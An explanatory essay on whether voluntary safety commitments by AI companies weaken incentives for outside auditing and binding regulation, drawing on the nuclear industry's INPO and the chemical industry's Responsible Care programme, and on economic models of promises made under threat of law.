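# Do voluntary safety commitments by AI companies weaken the incentive to build oversight?

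## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to follow a safety practice that no law requires. The leading AI companies have made many since 2023, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect those models from theft and publish more about what the models can do. Critics say that companies held only to their own promises have little reason to build oversight beyond them, and that the promises also make a law less likely. Defenders say that promises bring oversight sooner than a legislature could, show which practices work, and often become law. Nuclear operators and chemical makers ran their own safety programmes in the 1980s, and scholars have had a similar argument about the results ever since.

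A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer that publishes one may promise to run the tests without promising to let anyone outside check that it did. If no law requires such a check, the developer's board must decide whether to pay for an outside auditor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025, and names two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, that had promised to commission an outside review of whether they followed it. Six companies have now promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord of September 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Developers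 outside the accord therefore still have to decide whether to hire an auditor, and signatories have to decide how much to let the auditor see.

Besides paying the auditor's fee, the company would have to make staff available for interviews, have lawyers watch which documents leave the building, and accept a security risk from every outsider with access. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a flaw during a security review and later used it to get at the bank Capital One's data. In return, employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems that they kept from senior management. The audit also gives customers and governments a reason to believe the company. But much of the benefit goes to people who will never pay the company for it, such as strangers who would have been hurt by a misuse that the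 audit prevented.

### Promises, rules and who does the checking

Self-regulation means that companies, singly or through an industry body, write their own rules and police them, so it involves more than a voluntary commitment, which need not include any policing. Binding regulation means rules set by law, with a public body that can check compliance and impose penalties. Many schemes fall in between. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes, uses "co-regulation" for those in which an industry group shares the work with government. In Australia, for example, the telecoms industry drafts its own codes but must consult regulators and consumer groups before the communications regulator will register them.

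The word oversight covers three different activities, and the claim can be right about one of them and wrong about another.

A company can oversee itself through its safety staff and a board committee. These people can see almost everything, but they work for the organisation that wants to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

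In an outside audit, a third party with access to non-public information does the checking. Audits vary widely in value, and Brundage and colleagues grade them on four levels. At the lowest, which they equate with the best practice of early 2026, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. An audit's value also depends on what the auditor is asked to check, because a company can follow its own framework even if the framework is poor.

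State supervision adds the power to demand an explanation and to punish a bad one. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can order the recall of a medical device or withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares that regime with the voluntary commitments of AI developers and finds that, under the commitments, no outside body can require a developer to justify a safety decision or impose consequences for it. A company can buy more of the other two kinds of oversight whenever it likes, but it cannot supply state supervision. A voluntary commitment can therefore affect state supervision only by changing what legislators and officials do.

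### Three ways in which promises could leave oversight weaker

The simplest mechanism is financial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's board is considering an audit that costs $5 million, and the company expects to gain $3 million from it in avoided accidents and new contracts. The board declines because the audit would lose money. Now suppose that a law requires the audit, with a fine of $20 million and a one-in-four chance that the regulator catches a company without one. Skipping the audit now carries an expected fine of $5 million, which is more than the audit's net cost of $2 million, so the company buys it. Without the law, the expected fine is zero for skipping this audit or any further oversight, such as deeper access for the auditor, a second opinion or a larger monitoring team.

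Competition makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits will always cost something, however efficient they become, so developers who pay for them will fall behind those who don't. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, makes the critics' case that companies can break unenforceable promises without serious repercussions and that the pursuit of profit gives them reasons to do so.

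Displacement occurs when a voluntary programme makes a binding law less likely, later or weaker. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that self-regulation can dampen political support for binding rules by creating "the appearance of accountability without its substance." Industries have often hoped for this result. The OECD lists pre-empting formal regulation among the benefits of such schemes for businesses. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that the American chemical industry's trade association gave it as one reason for founding its safety programme. Displacement matters to the board in the example because it lowers the expected fine, which stays at zero if promises prevent a law.

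The remaining mechanism is unearned trust. A promise may reassure customers, investors and voters even if the company doesn't change its conduct. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government survey the next year found that they were not fully complying. This trust reduces the incentive to build oversight because the company benefits as soon as it signs. Lenox describes the problem as moral hazard, because membership of a programme works like insurance against lawsuits and public anger, and an insured firm has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

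These mechanisms support two different claims, which critics do not always distinguish. The first is that the absence of law weakens the incentive to build oversight. Testing this means comparing companies that have only made promises with companies subject to a law. The second is that the commitments themselves weaken the incentive. Testing that means comparing the present world with one that has neither promises nor law, which might well have less oversight.

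The expected-fine calculation supports only the claim about law, because the expected fine is zero whether or not the company has promised anything. Anyone who argues that the promises themselves do harm has to show that they displace law or create unearned trust, and that this harm outweighs whatever good they do. Displacement might do no harm if the law would have been a bad one, or if no law was coming anyway.

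A promise can directly raise or lower the value of an audit. Once the company has published its framework, an auditor can find that it breached a stated policy, which wasn't possible before. That gives the board a new reason to hire an auditor if it wants to repair breaches quietly, and a new reason not to if it fears a written record of a broken promise.

### The case for promises

Legislatures are slow, and in a new field they know less than the companies do. The OECD found that industries can often adjust their own schemes faster than governments can change a regulation, that they bring technical knowledge to the drafting, and that firms may comply more willingly with rules they helped write. Voluntary schemes are also easier to apply across borders than statutes. Critics overlook the harm that can occur before a law takes effect, which a voluntary audit this year may prevent and a mandatory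 audit in four years would come too late to stop.

A law written before anyone understands the hazard can also lock in the wrong practice. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), points to the American statute on environmental review, whose procedures have delayed clean-energy projects for years. He prefers that companies try a practice first, that the workable version spread through the industry, and that legislators then write it into law, a step called codification. His precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices became a foundation for federal rules. On this view, voluntary commitments test practices before they become law, and legislatures that wait for the results write better laws.

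Existing law can also create incentives without a safety statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that spreads through voluntary promises can become the standard for judging a company that didn't adopt it. BBB National Programs points out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI-specific law. The organisation runs self-regulatory schemes and has an interest in their reputation, but that doesn't change the legal point. A company that breaks a public promise may therefore face a penalty it would have avoided by saying nothing, which is an argument against the idea that promises themselves weaken the incentive to build oversight.

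Customers, insurers and employees add to the pressure. Large firms and government agencies would rather rely on one credible audit than test every model themselves. Some insurers have begun to exclude harms from AI because they cannot price them, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the data insurers lack. A company with a bad reputation also finds it harder to hire and keep good people. In the worked example, the $3 million includes all of these pressures. If it were $6 million, the company would buy the audit without a law requiring it.

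People disagree about how large the figure is in practice. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, doubt that markets will be enough without binding rules, because some developers sell little to businesses and the industry's profits may be years away. Liability can also either add to the pressure on firms or relieve it. Lenox notes that adhering to a common programme can help a firm defend itself in court even when its performance is below the norm.

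Reputation is the least dependable of these incentives, because companies in one industry share it. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies too. Each of those companies then had a reason to want an industry-wide safety programme, but also a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the industry's good name without paying for the safety measures that earn it. Lenox reports that the free riders in the chemical industry tended to be small firms, or firms for which chemicals were a sideline, and the programme survived without them. An AI developer that skips its audit while its rivals' audits reassure the public is also free riding. Whether the arrangement survives depends on how large and how dangerous that developer is.

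Few defenders of voluntary commitments think they are sufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that responsible scaling policies were no substitute for regulation and would probably never have universal adoption or adequate oversight. He supported them because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" if he believed the reverse. His main disagreement with the critics is therefore about whether voluntary commitments displace regulation, which is a question of fact.

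### What evidence could settle it

Companies that move between voluntary and legal regimes provide the best evidence on whether penalties change behavior. If a legal duty to audit comes into force and companies that had declined audits for years commission them within months, they had held off because no law required them. If companies were already buying audits that they had neither promised nor been required to buy, they were responding to customers, insurers or their own conscience. Rost observes that AI developers have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required. This is evidence against the view that companies do nothing without a law, but it doesn't show how much more they would build under one. Rost also admits that his comparison of six governance regimes cannot show whether the voluntary one performs worst because it is voluntary or because it covers the most capable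 systems.

Displacement is harder to observe, since a law that never passed leaves few traces. Legislators sometimes give an industry's promises as their reason for dropping or softening a bill, and researchers can look for such statements in the record. They can also compare when laws passed in places with and without promises. But companies often make promises because they see a law coming, so promises and laws will tend to appear together even if every promise delays the law that follows. Any measurement of displacement therefore has to account for this background threat, which is the chance, as companies see it, that a law or penalty will follow if voluntary measures fail.

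In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", an unexpectedly large mobile phone bill. The next year, the wireless industry's association revised its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold, keeping the right to return to it if companies did not comply. The prospect of a rule had led the industry to make a voluntary commitment, which then displaced the rule. Whether this left customers worse off depends on how the alerts compared with what the commission would have required.

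Other records can be read in two ways. American toymakers wrote a safety standard in 1976, and the OECD dates its conversion into a mandatory federal rule to 2012. A defender can say the rule codified the standard, while a critic can say the standard delayed the rule by 36 years. The dates cannot settle this, because nobody knows when a law would have come without the standard. Promises can also hasten a law by failing. From 1985, American direct marketers kept a list of people who did not want sales calls, but their association could discipline only its own members. The government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule. The OECD's 23 case studies are not a fair sample of how often such schemes succeed, because the OECD left out areas where self-regulation had not worked.

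Evidence of unearned trust has to measure both whether companies kept their promises and whether anyone relied on them. A study that finds broken promises still has to show that the promises led, for example, a customer to stop asking questions or a legislator to move on to another subject.

Comparisons between companies that made a promise and companies that did not are distorted by selection effects, meaning differences between the two groups that existed before anyone joined. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, were on the whole dirtier than non-members. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, perhaps for the legal and public cover, so this difference does not show that membership made firms dirtier. A better test follows each firm after it joins and compares its progress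 with that of a similar firm outside the programme.

Among AI companies, the bias may be in the opposite direction. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring companies tended to be early signatories. Signing may have improved their conduct, or companies that were already the most careful may have been the most willing to sign.

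## From 1979: nuclear operators and chemical makers police themselves

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling and partly melted. American nuclear operators already answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. Later that year they also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. As Camacho writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), they started from the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear power company. Chemical makers drew a similar lesson from the Bhopal disaster a few years later, but the programme they built was much looser. Both industries added self-regulation to laws that already applied to them, with very different results.

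### How INPO inspects a plant

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). That year it had 27 members, whose dues covered most of its $81.6 million budget and whose chief executives and presidents held all fourteen board seats. The people who ran the plants therefore also ran the organization that inspected them, which might be expected to make inspections lenient.

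INPO inspects plants against written performance objectives, which it draws up with the operators and which are often stricter than federal rules. Its inspection teams include peers, who are on loan from other utilities and do the same work at their own plants. The industry lent more than 600 peers for short assignments in 2006, and other utility employees worked at INPO for a year and a half or two years. Peers know from experience what a well-run control room looks like, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

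The team presents its findings at an exit meeting, which the company's chief executive attends. The company receives a written report and a single numerical rating of the plant's overall performance, which in the 1980s was 5 at worst. INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems. Neither side may share the report with outsiders without permission, so the public never learns the rating.

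If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and as a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never done so. Suspension would hurt mainly because the company would have trouble getting any insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for nuclear utilities, reads INPO's reports on the plants it covers.

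INPO does not give the NRC its findings on individual plants, though it encourages operators to let the agency read them on site. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require someone to report, it must make sure the agency receives the report. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Voluntary oversight can therefore be closer than state supervision, but the harder question is what happens when a company ignores the findings.

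### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's warnings for years at Peach Bottom, its two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), a letter from the company to the NRC, encloses a twelve-page history by INPO's president, Zack Pate. INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives that they were worried about supervision, accountability and "culture". The next inspection came early, in December 1985, and INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when management reacted defensively. He followed up in April 1986 with a check visit and a private meeting about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The NRC published similar criticisms in June. In October INPO inspected again and raised the rating slightly,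 to 4.

Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The agency learned this from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to improve conduct in the control room, and they went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act on their reports.

INPO then bypassed the chief executive. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that its improvements were unlikely to last. In September the plant received another rating of 5. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The interview notes described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

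Pate wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988 that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," and he blamed head office. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while apparently nobody at corporate level had been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other utility owners and the NRC's chairman. Within three weeks the company forwarded it to the NRC, accepted full responsibility and said it was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business. It also said it believed the letter raised "no new substantive issues."

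The NRC's penalties were public. In August 1988 the agency proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in NRC history, and fining 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The lost production cost far more than the fines. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's total bill at about $250 million, including repairs, replacement power and its share of the fine. The reactors restarted in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

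INPO correctly diagnosed the company's management problems more than two years before the shutdown, which defenders of self-regulation can cite in its favor. But the company didn't fix those problems, even though its chief executive heard the diagnosis in person more than once. The insurance link had no apparent benefit either. NEIL had made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover, and the company had agreed in November 1984, so NEIL was entitled to see the first five reports, but Pate's chronology includes no action by the insurer. The company changed course only after the NRC had closed the plant, and nobody can separate the effect of Pate's letter from the effect of two idle reactors.

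King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that receives a bad rating therefore cannot be sure the rating will stay private.

### Rees's explanation and the safety record

The standard account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees judges the institute a surprising success and calls its method "communitarian regulation", in which companies in the same position develop a shared idea of proper conduct, an "industrial morality", and hold one another to it. The title refers to their motive: a serious accident at one company hurts all of them, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

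Rees, the leading admirer of nuclear self-regulation, thinks it depended on binding regulation as well as peer pressure. In King and Lenox's summary of his work, he notes that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety did not risk losing its customers to a cheaper rival. He adds that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", able to punish any company that defied its peers.

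Plants have improved. In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made running at full power all year, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. But in 2002 INPO reported on damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, which was part of INPO's own system, and traced the damage partly to the plant's poor safety culture.

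It is much less clear how much of the improvement INPO caused. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator joined at the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, identify this as the general problem with studying programmes in concentrated industries. INPO's own comparison also begins in the early 1980s, after INPO had started work, so it includes no earlier trend to compare the change with.

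The government also raised its standards after Three Mile Island, as an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009. Operators had a commercial reason to run their plants steadily, too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives "the bulk of the credit" to the utilities' own teams and describes INPO as one of several bodies that helped. Finally, the measures that improved don't directly measure the risk of the severe accidents that people fear. Those accidents are so rare that a run of years without one is weak evidence of how likely the next one is.

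### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because most of its firms did not join its programme, Responsible Care. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable views of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The companies' own research suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical firm from another. Canadian producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, launched its version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

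To belong to the association, a company had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with the neighbours. They specified what procedures firms should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox observe that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning its production line or using less paper in its offices.

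Enforcement was weaker still. A member of the association's own board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a firm that persistently broke the codes, but it never had, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another.

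Members had promised to make their environmental and safety policies public. To test this, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

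### Members polluted more and had fewer accidents

King and Lenox had found that members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. They also compared how fast the two groups cleaned up. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their yearly emissions of listed chemicals, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

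King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity because raw tonnages would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They counted a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

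From 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a measure with a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was not significant in a second model that compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, partly because few firms did either. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

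Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In the basic version of King and Lenox's model, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. They also say that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so only looked dirtier at the start.

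Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that this work had not properly accounted for why firms join. If firms join because they find pollution unusually hard to cut, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. The second model avoids that problem but relies on the few firms that changed membership status, and on production figures that factories reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

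To solve this, they looked for plants whose membership had little to do with their own circumstances. For example, Dow Chemical might join Responsible Care partly because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. If such plants then pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely cause. The method assumes that cleaning up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

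A working version of the study, with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in members' pollution relative to their size. In several versions of the model, membership raised toxic air pollution for a given size of plant by 7–9%. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

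The same two economists then studied accidents and got the opposite result. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Members had a higher raw accident rate, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 for non-members, but they also tended to run larger and more dangerous plants.

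To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an air-pollution law that obliged some firms to cut certain hazardous emissions whether or not they joined. Those firms could promise to pollute less at little extra cost, so they were more likely to join, for reasons unrelated to accidents. With this method, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

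The larger number calls for caution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, show that it was significant only at the 10% level and that the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The model also predicts that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the kinds most closely related to the codes. The second figure covers a subset of the accidents in the first and so cannot be larger, which means that these estimates must be rough and that the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

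Membership may not have reduced accidents at all in later years. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the period from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years and the first firms to join, or that other firms had caught up.

The programme made its members safer but more polluting, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain by the different costs and rewards of the two goals. A company can prevent many accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and by requiring plants to audit their own safety. Workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution, however, usually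 takes new equipment or a redesigned process, and since the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, a firm that spent the money might get nothing back.

This explains why members failed to cut pollution, but not why they would emit more than they would have outside the programme. One possible reason is moral hazard, meaning that a polluter may relax once it has joined. King and Lenox had raised this possibility before anyone estimated such an effect. None of the three studies observed it directly, so it remains a conjecture, but it is the mechanism that critics of voluntary commitments would predict.

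### What outside certification added

The association began to tighten the programme in 1996 with voluntary visits by industry peers, which were not audits. In June 2002 it approved certification by independent auditors, which became mandatory from 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Research may have contributed to these changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King says that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme.

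Many accounts attributed Responsible Care's disappointing results to a lack of certification, so introducing it made a good test. Researchers could compare the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change among non-members, who needed no certificate. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made this comparison for 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

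Neither result proves that the effect was zero, since serious accidents are rare and emissions vary from year to year. But the auditors were assessing management systems rather than safety or pollution. A firm earned its certificate by showing that it had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study. The standard set no limit on emissions, so an auditor could honestly certify a plant that polluted heavily if it had such a system.

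The programme still runs on this basis. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo third-party audits and reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the programme.

The association founded Responsible Care partly to head off regulation, but new rules came anyway. In 1992 the federal workplace-safety agency issued a standard on preventing chemical accidents. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. As with the toymakers' standard, defenders can argue that voluntary practices were written into law, while critics can argue that the programme delayed regulation. The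 figures do rule out the strongest version of the displacement claim, that an industry's promises stop lawmaking altogether.

### Why the nuclear operators had more grip

Both programmes began after a disaster at one company had damaged all the others, and both relied heavily on embarrassment among chief executives. Their founders expected firms to police one another because an accident at one could hurt them all. The chemical industry had reason to expect this. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care.

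The pollution studies make that finding less comforting. Other firms may have suffered less because the programme prevented accidents, or because outsiders trusted its members more than they should have. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to actually protect the fish, or they will all go hungry. The chemical makers had come together to protect a reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people believe about pollution rather than by reducing it. A nuclear operator has less room for this, because a reactor accident can destroy the company's most valuable asset, which publicity can't restore.

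INPO also had only 27 members, so it could inspect every plant and its president could meet any chief executive in person. Every operator belonged, which left no free riders, whereas about nine in ten chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample stayed outside Responsible Care. The chemical association also had little leverage over its own members, because a firm it expelled could go on making chemicals, while a nuclear utility that INPO suspended might have to operate without insurance.

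The two voluntary bodies differed most in their connection to the state. INPO had the NRC behind it, and at Peach Bottom the agency had to act before the company would. The chemical industry had regulators too, but they had no comparable role in making members follow the codes. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can examine individual firms and impose sanctions. INPO's admirers have tended to agree. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, its co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

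That arrangement is now under strain. The White House has directed the NRC to move resources from oversight to licensing, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. A regulator is thus using the success of a voluntary system as a reason to do less, so the system is displacing state supervision rather than a statute. Meanwhile, several reactor startups are reluctant to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's supplier scheme. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

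## From 1998: economic models of promises made under threat of law

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to close Peach Bottom. The leading AI companies faced a less definite threat when they made their promises in 2023, because a law regulating them might never pass. In the late 1990s, economists began modelling what companies will promise in that position. They were writing about pollution, but their reasoning applies to anything that costs a company money and benefits other people, including oversight of an AI company.

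### Bargaining over a law that may never pass

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied deals in which a company avoids a law by promising a regulator that it will cut pollution. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, course notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, models such a deal as a three-player game. The regulator moves first and either offers the company an agreement or does nothing. The company then accepts or rejects any offer. If there is no agreement, the legislature passes a law with probability p, which represents the background threat of legislation.

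The company wants the lowest expected cost, while the regulator wants the highest net benefit to society, which is the benefit of cleaner air minus what the company spends on it. The model also assumes that a company can meet a voluntary target more cheaply than a legal one because it can choose its own method.

Let cV be the cost of one unit of abatement done voluntarily, cM the cost of one unit done under the law, and aM the number of units the law would require. The company accepts a promise of a units if

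cV × a ≤ p × cM × aM

The left side is what the promise costs the company, and the right side is what the company expects to pay if it refuses. The company will therefore promise at most p × cM × aM / cV. The regulator also has a minimum, since it will reject any agreement worth less to society than a chance p of getting the law.

In the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that with a single company there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. A stronger threat generally produces a stricter agreement. If the threat is strong enough, the agreement can reach the level best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

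### A worked example

In another example with invented figures, a bill would require an AI company to commission 10 outside audits at $1.5 million each, but the company could arrange equally good audits voluntarily for $1 million each. If it promises nothing, its expected cost is $15 million × p, and the expected number of audits is 10 × p. For now, the example assumes that the public cares only about this number.

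| Chance that the bill passes | Company's expected cost without a promise | Fewest audits the public would accept | Most audits the company would promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | $7.5 million | 5 | 7.5 |
| 67% | $10 million | 6.7 | 10 |
| 90% | $13.5 million | 9 | 13.5 |

Once the bill has a two-thirds chance of passing, the company would rather promise all 10 audits than risk the law. At 90% it would promise more than the bill requires, and at 10% almost nothing. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat, which is consistent with the table.

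When p is zero, the company may still commission some audits because they are profitable. Suppose the first would bring it $1.8 million in avoided accidents and new contracts, the second $1.3 million and the third $0.8 million. It buys only two, however much a third would protect other people. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) count only measures beyond the profitable ones. The table does the same, so its zeros mean no audits beyond those two.

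The example supports the critics' point about incentives without a law, but it also means that a company can have a strong incentive before any law exists, as long as it expects one.

### Who gains from the deal

At p = 0.5, any promise between 5 and 7.5 audits suits both sides. If the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it asks for 7.5. The company then pays what it expected to pay under the bill, and the public gets 2.5 more audits than it expected. If the company can make the final offer, it promises 5 and saves $2.5 million, while the public gets only what it expected from the bill. Equal bargaining power might produce 6.25. Both sides can gain only because voluntary audits cost less than mandatory ones. If voluntary audits also cost $1.5 million each, the most the company would promise is 5, which is the least the regulator would accept.

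Now suppose that the company promises 3 audits and the bill dies. The company saves $4.5 million, and expected oversight falls from 5 audits to 3. The regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model would never agree to this. Displacement does the most damage when nobody who can keep the bill alive insists on more, as when a company makes its promise unilaterally and legislators lose interest, or when the public's negotiators settle for too little.

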